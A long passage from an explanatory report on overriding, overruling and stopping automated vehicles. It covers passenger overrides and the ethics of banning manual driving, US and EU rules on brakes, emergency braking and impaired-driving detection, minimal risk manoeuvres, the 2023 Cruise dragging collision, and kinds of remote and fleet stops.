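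In the third case, a car's owner leaves a party drunk and wants to drive home, and the car can detect that the owner is drunk. A request for confirmation stops someone who touched the controls by accident, but a drunk owner who wants to drive will confirm. Lütge and colleagues also suggest that the car could ask before the trip whether the driver has taken drugs or alcohol, but this relies on an honest answer from someone with impaired judgement. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limiting the override, and Lütge and colleagues don't specify how far to limit it.

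If the car can drive the whole way, refusing manual control to a drunk owner seems right. The owner still gets home, so the refusal is much less of a burden than an ordinary car that won't start. If the last five kilometres are outside the operational design domain, the car should warn the owner before leaving and offer a destination it can reach. Otherwise it might have to hand over control on a dark road or leave the owner there.

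Limiting the override during a trip with Level 2 assistance could be dangerous, because a drunk driver is still the only person supervising the car and may be braking for a child. Any restriction has to stop the trip from starting or bring the car safely to a halt, while the brake pedal keeps working. The AI4People condition on impaired drivers does not distinguish between these situations. It also covers only drivers, but a Level 4 car might carry a sober ten-year-old travelling alone, who may be right about a hazard such as a cable but should not be steering.

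### Arguments for and against a right to override

Self-determination is the most direct argument for an override. It has three premises:

1. People are entitled to make the decisions that are properly theirs.
2. How their own car moves is one of those decisions.
3. A car that its occupant cannot override transfers the decision to someone else, such as the manufacturer.

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) argues that a person's driving style expresses moral attitudes, including respect for others and care for vulnerable road users. If technology bypasses the driver's judgement, engineers or policymakers may end up making personal decisions that they have no right or particular competence to make. For this reason, a speed control that the driver could not override even in an emergency might be a problem.

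A car's movements on a public road also concern the cyclist beside it, and nobody has to tolerate aggressive driving because it expresses the driver's character. But many driving decisions mostly affect the people inside. A passenger may want gentler cornering because a child feels sick, or a longer gap to the lorry ahead because a short one is frightening. A car can respect both wishes without letting anyone steer, so self-determination supports a right to influence the driving more clearly than it supports a right to a steering wheel. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that indirect control through settings would fully satisfy the principle of autonomy, and it plainly wouldn't for someone who values the act of driving.

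The safety argument against an override has three premises as well:

1. Within its domain, the system crashes less often than a person would.
2. An override replaces the system with a person.
3. Nobody should impose an avoidable risk on others without a good reason.

Crash rates are a weak point in this argument because they are averages over millions of kilometres, while people choose when to override. They may do so exactly when the system is failing, or when nothing is wrong, as the passenger beside the tractor did. The relevant comparison is between the number of crashes that overrides prevent and the number they cause.

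In this invented example, passengers try to override a Level 4 system 10,000 times. The last column shows what happens after an update halves the number of hazards that the system misses but passengers notice.

| Design | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Net effect | Net effect after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate override | 30 | 50 | 20 more crashes | 35 more crashes |
| Two-second delay | 12 | 8 | 4 fewer crashes | 2 more crashes |
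| No override | 0 | 0 | No change | No change |

The delayed override is best at first, and leaving it out is best after the update. This supports the general idea behind the AI4People rule, that the override matters less as automation improves. But the rule is weakened by its reliance on SAE levels, which do not measure how many hazards a system misses. It treats all Level 4 shuttles alike, although a shuttle with poor sensors could need an immediate override more than an excellent shuttle would. If anyone collected real figures of this kind, a manufacturer could include them in its safety case.

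Some people defend the override on grounds of responsibility. Nobody deserves blame for something they could not control, so if courts are going to blame the person in the car, that person needs a way to control the car. The same principle would also be satisfied if courts stopped blaming people who have no control.

An override can expose passengers to unfair blame. If a Level 4 car with a brake pedal hits a pedestrian, a lawyer may ask why the passenger, who was reading, didn't press it. A defender of the override could reply that passengers shouldn't give up control for an immunity the law has not yet granted. A country that lets manufacturers remove the override should therefore free occupants from liability for the driving at the same time. Level 2 assistance must keep the override because the driver remains responsible throughout.

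One argument against making everyone depend on an override is that it would exclude people who cannot drive. Santoni de Sio and Fossa connect independent travel with work, education, medical care, political involvement and seeing other people. Someone who cannot drive because of a disability would usually be poorly suited to sharing control with a car too, so they would get these benefits only from a vehicle that never needs its passenger to drive. If the law required a qualified driver on board to take over when needed, a blind person still could not travel alone by car.

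A steering wheel that nobody has to touch doesn't exclude anyone by itself, although it takes up space that a designer might want for a wheelchair. Lütge and colleagues mention in an endnote that an override need not involve a wheel or pedal and could work through an interface that keeps the vehicle accessible. For example, a passenger could ask the vehicle aloud to pull over. Accessibility is therefore a reason not to require a passenger who can drive, but it is not a reason to deny a passenger who cannot drive some means of intervening.

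### Control over the trip

Much of the dispute about overrides concerns the wheel and pedals, but people may care more about choosing where they go. Santoni de Sio and Fossa use the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of vehicle control into three levels. The table applies these levels to two vehicles.

| Level of control | What it covers | Car with Level 2 assistance | Robotaxi without a wheel |
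|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Turning the wheel, pressing the pedals | Driver, with the system's help | ADS |
| Tactical | Overtaking, turning, stopping, choosing a speed | Driver, with the system's help | ADS, possibly within the passenger's settings |
| Strategic | Whether to travel, where to, by which route and in which vehicle | Driver | Passenger, within what the company offers |

A steering override works at the operational and tactical levels. Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat self-determination at these levels as one kind of autonomy, and the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility as another. The two can conflict, because keeping people in control of driving decisions favours partial automation, while giving everyone the freedom to travel favours full automation. A robotaxi without a steering wheel takes no steering control away from a blind passenger and gives them much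 more control over the trip. A keen driver who switches to it from an ordinary car loses control of the steering and may gain only some free time.

Passengers can lose strategic control as well. Somebody might want to avoid a particular road to protect their privacy, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that relying on automated vehicles could make it harder to change the route in time. A company could also refuse to serve a district, or choose a route that suits its fleet better than its passenger. For either problem, letting passengers change the destination during the trip, choose between routes and see why the service has refused a request would make more sense than a steering override. These controls rarely create the immediate danger that a steering override can, so companies have little safety reason to withhold them.

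Public decisions limit all these choices. Santoni de Sio and Fossa count the ability to influence transport policy as a third kind of autonomy. They cite David Collingridge's example of citizens who could comment on the best route for a new road but not on whether they needed one. A city could make the same mistake by consulting residents about the stop button in its robotaxis without asking whether they would prefer more buses.

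### Should manual driving end?

If risk to other people can justify removing an override, it might also justify stopping people from driving at all. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that selling driverless cars is unethical if the cars are no safer than human drivers, but that driving will be unethical once driverless cars reduce the risks to third parties. Human drivers, they say, will then be the moral equivalent of drunk robots. The comparison has some force, because few people would allow a robot on the road if it drove much worse than other robots, and a pedestrian hit by a bad driver is no better off if the driver is human.

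Bhargava and Berkey (2016) reach a similar view in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that, under conditions they consider plausible, choosing to drive a standard vehicle when an automated one is available would be like choosing to drive drunk instead of sober, and so would be impermissible. They also argue that the state would be justified in banning the production, sale and purchase of new standard vehicles, and that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination support compulsory use of automated vehicles too.

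The dispute is about whether a risk becomes wrong because a safer alternative exists. Suppose, using invented figures, that sober drivers injure someone outside the car five times in every 50 million kilometres, and automated vehicles do so once. Automated vehicles have not made sober drivers more dangerous, so a defender of manual driving can say that a risk society accepted last year should still be acceptable. Supporters of a ban can answer that people judge drunk drivers partly by the alternatives they had, such as waiting or calling a taxi.

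That answer needs limits. Someone who keeps an old car without automatic emergency braking also exposes pedestrians to more risk than necessary, yet few people would consider this as bad as drunk driving. A supporter of a ban has to show that the difference in risk is large and that switching to an automated car is reasonably easy. Switching would not be easy for someone who cannot afford an automated car or lives where none can operate.

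The vaccination comparison has a similar difficulty. Both measures burden individuals to protect others, but a vaccination takes a few minutes, while giving up driving lasts for life. Bhargava and Berkey's legal proposal is milder than their moral claim, because a ban on new standard vehicles would not by itself take existing cars off the road.

Jordan argues in *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars* that automating driving would deprive people of a skill and leave them more dependent on technology companies. A dishwasher frees its owner for something more rewarding, but driving is itself a skill that needs judgement, including the ability to negotiate with other road users through social cues. Jordan also finds it hard to imagine automated vehicles managing such negotiation, but that doubt is much less convincing now. Waymo alone provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten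 US cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

The worry about dependence is harder to dismiss, because a person who can no longer drive has to accept whatever terms the remaining companies offer. The pleasure of driving matters too, though a racetrack could provide much of it without putting pedestrians at risk. Both are reasons to look for a less drastic way of reducing the danger, but neither gives anyone a right to endanger others as much as they like.

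Safeguards in manually driven cars could be an alternative to banning manual driving. Suppose manual driving causes five injuries in every 50 million kilometres and automated driving causes one, so a ban would prevent four. If automatic braking and similar equipment reduced the manual rate to two, the ban would prevent only one. Legislators should therefore compare automated vehicles with the safest practical form of manual driving, which may be much safer than the average car on the road today. They could also restrict manual driving in a crowded city centre long before considering restrictions in the countryside.

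The US government is not currently planning to ban human driving. In its national strategy of September 2026, it expects people to keep driving alongside automated vehicles through a long transition, as Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* reports. Holding off on a ban seems justified by the arguments as well as the politics. Sparrow and Howard's case for a ban depends on lower risks to third parties, which can't be established from figures for occupants, or for a whole country from results in a few mapped cities.

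### Vehicles without a wheel or pedals

Manual driving remains legal, but regulators are also accommodating vehicles that nobody inside can drive. When the UN's vehicle forum approved its rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, it also adopted amendments to roughly 90 existing regulations. UN News describes these as clarifications that keep the older rules applicable to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. A manufacturer can then leave out the brake pedal but must still comply with the braking rules.

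The United States is reviewing its safety standards one at a time. Standard No. 135, on the brakes of cars and light trucks, requires a foot-operated pedal. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to apply this requirement only to vehicles with manual driving controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), stopping distances would stay the same, but for a vehicle without a pedal, measurement would begin when the system sends its electronic command to brake. An onboard system would have to control the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on external signals. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, since there would be no driver to watch it.

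The law firm's safety reason for removing the pedal is that a passenger might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS. This is the same concern as in the tractor case. The case of the fallen cable gets less attention. Ismail (2026), in *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*, found a footnote in which NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to direct the vehicle to stop, or how the vehicle should respond. Ismail thinks, reasonably, that the agency should have settled this while removing the pedal. The industry consortium AVSC had already addressed the question in a 2020 best practice on emergency interruptions by passengers. It reported no consensus on how to balance a passenger's control against unexpected effects in traffic, but recommended giving passengers some way to intervene.

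NHTSA extended the comment period on the brake proposal by 30 days, and the existing standard remains in force until a final rule takes effect. Until then, manufacturers can put a robotaxi on the road in three ways, one of which is disputed.

Waymo keeps the steering wheel and pedals in its vehicles, so it needs no exemption. Amazon-owned Zoox requested one for its vehicles, which have no steering wheel. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA approved paid rides in them, subject to state and local permission. The limit is 2,500 vehicles over two years (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

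Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab as meeting all applicable standards without applying for an exemption. The car began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency is examining how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to the vehicle. According to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026), NHTSA has also asked whether Tesla relied on temporary manual controls for the certification, and whether occupants can move the car from the touchscreen, since a car without a steering wheel may still have other manual controls. Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline but asked NHTSA to keep the main technical information confidential, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab*,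 so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

By early December 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards for vehicles without manual controls, covering brakes, gear displays, windscreen defrosting, wipers, tyre information and lighting. The lighting proposal, made in October, would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls and set specifications for optional cyan lamps that show when an ADS is driving. None of the changes is final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a workshop that staff were working on final versions and hoped to issue them soon, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*, published on 3 December. The Cybercab audit had produced no further public result by then. Tesla had expanded the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

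Final rules would remove the need for exemptions, and with it the cap on vehicle numbers, but would not set a test of how well the vehicles drive. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that NHTSA has yet to propose performance standards for automated driving systems. On the day it proposed removing the brake pedal, the agency withdrew a planned voluntary programme of federal oversight because industry responses suggested that few companies would join. It can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, and it has begun pilot tests at simulated junctions for a first driving standard. If the pedal rule comes first, US passengers will lose the brake before the government has a standard test of the driving system.

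## Safeguards that act without or against the driver

A car that keeps its wheel and pedals can still overrule the person using them. Most new cars beep at inattentive drivers, steer them back into their lane and brake if the driver fails to. These functions are safeguards, which are features built in to prevent harm by warning, limiting or correcting the driver or the driving system. Safeguards differ mainly in what a driver who disagrees can do about them.

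| Type of safeguard | Example | What a driver who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Beep when the car exceeds the speed limit | Ignore it |
| Resistance | Accelerator pedal that pushes back at the speed limit | Press harder |
| Intervention the driver can overrule | Emergency braking under UN rules | Press the accelerator to the floor or use the indicator |
| Intervention the driver cannot overrule | Speed limiter on a heavy lorry in the EU | Nothing during the trip |
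| Refusal to start | Alcohol interlock | Give an acceptable breath sample |

The driver can correct fewer of the mistakes made by safeguards further down the table, so those safeguards have to be more accurate. But their mistakes aren't always more physically dangerous. An interlock that wrongly stops a car from starting leaves a sober driver stuck in a car park, while a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may get hit from behind before its driver realises there is something to override.

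### Speed, lanes and emergency braking

Since July 2024, the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required every new car sold in the European Union to include intelligent speed assistance, emergency lane keeping and automatic emergency braking. *General Safety Regulation* (Hynd, 2025) summarises the technical rules, which the research company TRL helped the European Commission to develop.

Speed assistance works above 20 km/h, and the manufacturer decides whether it warns the driver or slows the car. A warning can start as a light and add a sound or vibration after three to six seconds, or it can be something the driver only feels. A car that slows itself cuts engine power and may also use the brakes. The regulation requires that drivers can still exceed the limit, which they do in a self-slowing car by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the assistance off, but it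 turns back on the next time the car starts.

Drivers need to be able to override the system because its accuracy is modest, and a limit that they could not exceed would require far better information. In a 400-kilometre road test, the system must identify the speed limit correctly for at least 90% of the distance, so a car can pass after being wrong for 40 kilometres. It has to recognise explicit signs but not limits that follow from a general rule, such as one for streets with lighting. The system must also maintain its performance for 14 years, although manufacturers that rely on maps have to supply free updates for only seven. If a car on a motorway detects the 50 km/h sign on a slip road and starts to slow down, the driver can override this by pressing the accelerator.

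Emergency lane keeping steers the car back only when there is an imminent threat, such as leaving the road or drifting towards oncoming traffic. The driver must be able to override both this system and emergency braking. Switching off either system takes a separate sequence of actions, and both come back on at the next start. Audible warnings must be easy to silence, and silencing them must not disable anything else. This is sensible, because people who can't stand the noise will otherwise turn off emergency braking to get rid of it.

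UN Regulation No. 152 sets the requirements for emergency braking in cars and vans. According to Hynd, the system warns the driver about 0.8 seconds before it brakes, if there is time, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more. Few drivers can react in 0.8 seconds, so the car usually brakes first. It should avoid a collision at speeds up to about 40 km/h. From 60 km/h it may only slow to 35, but that removes about two-thirds of the impact energy. A driver who has seen the danger and wants to steer round it can cancel the braking by flooring the accelerator or using the indicator.

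The United States has a more demanding standard. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* targets crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. NHTSA's 2024 final rule requires the car to add to weak braking and to brake on its own if the driver does not, at up to 90 miles per hour (145 km/h) when there is a vehicle ahead. Manufacturers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, though a control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may turn it off as a side effect. Police cars are an exception. A clause reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Automatic emergency braking* lets a dealer or repair shop give them a temporary off switch, presumably because officers sometimes have to drive very close to another car.

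On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for carmakers to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency also asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. A safety group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially odd because the Transportation Department is also speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too.

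False braking is a problem, at least on lorries. Drivers have reported systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, and a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints. In some of those cases the truck stopped completely in a travel lane with nothing ahead. A car that does this at 145 km/h, with no off switch, could kill someone, so some caution about the high-speed tests is reasonable. The risk is a weaker reason to postpone the daylight tests at town speeds, and NHTSA could have kept the 2029 deadline for those.

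TRL predicted that the EU's whole package of vehicle safety measures would prevent nearly 25,000 deaths and 141,000 serious injuries between 2021 and 2037. The forecast covers dozens of interacting measures, including stronger windscreen and crash tests, so it cannot be used to estimate how many lives any one safeguard will save.

### The US mandate on impaired drivers

All the EU safeguards described so far leave the driver some way to carry on, but one ordered by the US Congress may not. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law orders a federal safety standard that would require new passenger vehicles to have "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology". Opponents call it the "kill switch" law. Its supporters named it after the Abbas family, five of whom died in January 2019 when a driver with almost four times the legal alcohol limit hit their car.

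NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the definition. A system can qualify in either of two ways, or by combining them:

- It passively monitors how the driver performs, to "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired".
- It passively and accurately detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre in most states.

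In both cases the system must also be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that the occupants don't have to do anything, whereas an interlock requires the driver to blow into a tube. The first route covers more than drunkenness, since illness or exhaustion could also impair a driver's performance.

The statute requires a car that can prevent its driver from driving, but it does not give the police or the government a button for shutting down cars. Even The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the law, accepts that there is no such button and adds that the law does not require a car to switch itself off on the motorway. In The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, an Associated Press story, the head of the distillers' trade association says "there is no switch". That is right about remote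 control, but it plays down the car's required ability to stop its driver from driving.

The definition doesn't specify how long a refusal lasts, how a sober person can contest it, whether there is an exception for emergencies or who may keep the data. Thomas Massie, the Republican congressman who led an attempt to cut off the mandate's funding, gives the example of a mother whose car classifies her as impaired after she swerves in a snowstorm to miss a neighbour's pet. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) focuses more on privacy, because many cars already send data to manufacturers and insurers. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which helped draft the law, opposes any system that collects, stores or sells driver data, and the head of the industry's sensor programme has promised that the data would never leave the vehicle. NHTSA could make that promise a binding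 requirement, which would remove much of the privacy objection.

Massie prefers interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions. NHTSA agrees that interlocks work for that group, but they cannot stop someone who has not yet been convicted.

### What the sensors would measure

There are three main kinds of sensor. A breath sensor samples the air near the driver and estimates how much alcohol it contains. A touch sensor, perhaps in the start button, shines light into the skin and estimates blood alcohol from how the tissue absorbs it. A camera tracks eye movements and facial features, and the car may combine this with signs such as weaving within the lane. Because the camera system infers impairment from behaviour instead of measuring alcohol, it could in principle detect impairment from drugs, but it could also mistake tiredness for drunkenness.

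NHTSA has worked with carmakers on breath and touch sensors since 2008. Several US states have tested breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the driver has to direct a breath at the sensor. As of February 2026, no production car could passively detect whether a driver was at the legal limit. Most driver-monitoring cameras on the market monitor for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and NHTSA knew of only one announced effort to put camera-based alcohol detection in production vehicles.

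A federal standard also needs a test that gives manufacturers a clear pass or fail, and it is impractical to keep human subjects at a blood alcohol concentration of exactly 0.08 percent. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype device that imitates the breath of someone who has been drinking, and is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors. Cameras would need different test tools.

### False alarms over 227 billion trips

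Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, according to an AAA Foundation figure that NHTSA cites. The US health agency CDC estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. These figures come from different surveys, but together they suggest that about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. The table shows what would happen if every car had a detector equally accurate for drunk and sober drivers.

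| Accuracy | Drunk trips stopped | Drunk trips missed | Sober trips stopped | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 126 million | 1.3 million | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| 99.9% | 127 million | 127,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 99.99% | 127 million | 13,000 | 23 million | 85% |

Most alarms from a detector that is right 999 times in 1,000 would still be false, because sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect to be stopped without cause about once a year. NHTSA's estimate for 99.9% accuracy is lower than this rate implies, at millions to tens of millions of false alarms and missed detections combined, but the agency doesn't show its calculation. The estimate may be lower because a sensor would rarely misjudge people who have drunk nothing, so most errors would involve drivers near the limit. NHTSA knows of no technology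 that is even claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 g/dL or higher. If a 99.9% detector prevented every one of those deaths, it would wrongly stop about 18,000 trips for each life saved, by the table's figures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each stop lasts. If drivers could clear it in ten minutes, they would wait a total of 3,000 hours per life saved, which many people would accept. If each false alarm lasted a whole day, the total would be almost 50 years. Some stops would also do more serious harm, for instance by stranding a person who is fleeing a violent partner.

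A second test would help more than a slightly better sensor. Suppose a car is blocked from moving only if a passive sensor flags the driver and a breath test confirms the result, each with 99.9% accuracy. If their errors were independent, about 227,000 sober trips a year would be blocked instead of 227 million, while missed drunk trips would roughly double to 254,000. The errors would not be fully independent, because mouthwash could trigger false positives in both tests if both measure breath. It is also unclear whether the law would allow this design, since a breath test requires the driver to act. NHTSA would have to decide whether only the first step must be passive.

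The timing of detection also matters. NHTSA considers keeping a parked car from moving likely to be effective, but stopping a moving car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences". Alcohol interlocks in Europe avoid this problem. According to Hynd, they may only prevent the vehicle from starting and must not affect a running engine, and EU law requires cars to accommodate an interlock but does not require anyone to fit one.

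NHTSA missed the statutory deadline of November 2024 for a final rule. The law allows up to three more years if no standard can meet the general requirements of US vehicle safety law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the funding. In April, another Republican, Chip Roy, introduced an amendment to repeal the mandate. Supporters have also pressed the agency, and Dingell and Lujan (2025) asked its new administrator to implement the mandate fully. The Blaze found in late October 2026 that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule.

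The statute gives carmakers at least two years to comply after a final rule, so even a rule issued this month would not bind them before December 2028. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* correctly rejects the rumour in its title. Voluntary systems may arrive sooner, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features against impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030.

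### How a car stops without its driver

A moving car needs a safer way to stop than cutting the engine. For Level 3 systems on motorways, this is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which follows an unanswered transition demand or a severe failure. Under UNECE Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer must declare which failures will trigger it immediately.

The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most. The options include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the lane it is already in. A car that cannot change lanes by itself has to stop in its current lane, and UNECE limits systems without this ability to 60 km/h. Faster systems must be able to pull over. Stopping in lane is tolerable in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are already moving slowly, but much more dangerous in fast traffic.

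To pull over, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally stays in its lane for the first three seconds. It may slow down to suit the traffic in the next lane. It then switches from the hazard lights to the indicator and checks for vehicles coming up from behind. It should not make them brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3 in an ordinary lane change. UNECE's higher limit makes sense when the alternative is a stationary car in a live lane. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line.

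The car may exceed the usual braking limit of 4 metres per second squared only for very short jolts to wake the driver or after a severe failure. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so at that limit:

- From 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the car needs 16.7² ÷ 8, or about 35 metres, and 4 seconds.
- From 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), it needs 36.1² ÷ 8, or about 163 metres, and 9 seconds.

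The speed is a little more than twice as high in the second case, but the distance is almost five times as long. A car could stop much sooner by braking as hard as possible, but that would endanger the traffic behind. A driver following one second behind at 130 km/h might take 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the follower can just avoid it by braking at about 4.5. If the car in front brakes at 8, the follower needs more than 10, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. The gentle limit therefore protects people who had no part in the failure, but it also keeps the car moving for longer. When there is an obstacle ahead, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre instead and may brake as hard as it can.

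Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system. These rules assume that someone is in the driver's seat, which is not true of a robotaxi.

### From minimal to mitigated risk

UN Regulation No. 185, which also covers vehicles without a driver, uses a different term, "mitigated risk condition", for the state a vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. GlobalAutoRegs lists a drafting change of May 2026 that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the annexes with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal". A car stopped in the middle lane with its hazard lights on is safer than one driving on with broken sensors, but its risk is not minimal.

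The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and which of its systems still work. The parallel global regulation does include a braking figure in one of its tables, and GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to set it at the familiar 4 metres per second squared.

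This flexibility suits robotaxis. A robotaxi with a faulty rear sensor might safely drive 300 metres to a side street, and a rule requiring it to stop immediately would put its passengers in more danger. But the flexibility also gives an inspector less to check. A manufacturer will have to show in its safety case that the vehicle picks a good place to stop, including in situations its engineers find hard to imagine.

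### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. It then moved again to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

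The robotaxi pulled over because of a safeguard in its software that was supposed to clear the lane after certain collisions. This is usually a good idea, since a stationary car at night can cause a second crash. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find out what had gone wrong, found that the system had detected the impact but misclassified it as a collision with the side of the car. After a frontal collision with a person, it should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras the whole time, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

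The software needed to account for uncertainty about whether a person was under the car. Suppose that staying put carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash as bad as dragging somebody. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that a person is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. The chance is probably that low after two cars scrape each other, but it is certainly higher when a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of the bumper and the sensors cannot detect her.

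On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement when they met the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to review its response, reported in January 2024 that employees had intended the video to show the dragging, but connection problems had interfered with it and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

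In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if today's 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States had the same flaw and each drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be 4 to 40 such collisions annually.

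Existing rules would have addressed only part of the flaw. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped at the kerb with a person beneath it could meet that definition. The same regulation lets an on-board or remote operator request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, which at least gives the operator a chance to look first. For automated lane keeping, UNECE lets a car drive off again by itself after an emergency stop, but the system must also respond to any collision that a careful human would have recognised, for example by staying at a standstill where national traffic law requires it. That requirement fits the Cruise case best, although it helps only if the system identifies what the car has hit.

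No company can rehearse such a crash with a real person, so engineers depend on dummies and simulation. UN News reports that the new UN rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, but somebody still has to think of the scenarios. Near misses on real roads could suggest some scenarios if manufacturers had to report these incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting duty in April 2026. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but they need not report one that reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place, or that comes into conflict with other road users on the way. For example, the duty would not cover a robotaxi that forces a cyclist onto the pavement while pulling over and then parks correctly.

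## Stop buttons, remote stops and fleet shutdowns

The safeguards in an automated vehicle act when its software detects a reason to. People also want to be able to stop the vehicle on their own judgement, and "kill switch" is a popular name for at least five ways of doing so. Opponents of the US mandate on impaired drivers call it a "kill switch" law, but it requires none of them.

| Kind of stop | Who may use it | What signal travels | What the vehicle does | How long it takes | If the link fails |
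|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's stop request | Anyone on board | A button press or spoken request to the driving system | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Seconds to minutes, depending on the road | Still works, as it needs no outside link |
| Hardware emergency stop | Staff or passengers, in some shuttles | A break in an electrical circuit | Brakes hard or loses drive power | A second or two at low speed | Needs no radio; a broken wire can itself cause a stop |
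| Order from police or firefighters | Emergency officials | A call to remote staff, or a message naming a zone to avoid | Stops, moves or leaves the zone | In California, 30 seconds to get an answer or two minutes for the company to pass on a zone | Officials need manual controls or a tow truck |
| Remote termination | The company's remote staff | A command over the mobile network | Ends the trip with a controlled stop | Under a second to send, then the time to stop | The command doesn't arrive |
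| Fleet grounding | The company or a regulator | A command to every vehicle, or a legal order to the company | Takes no more trips, and usually returns to the depot | Minutes to hours, or weeks if the law requires notice | Someone has to collect the vehicles that cannot be reached |

### The passenger's request and the red button

The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022 and amended since, requires that passengers be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The 2022 text sets no time limit for reaching a safe stopping place, so a passenger who makes this request on a long bridge may have to wait until the vehicle has crossed it. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock as soon as it is safe, and passengers must be able to get out of a stationary vehicle.

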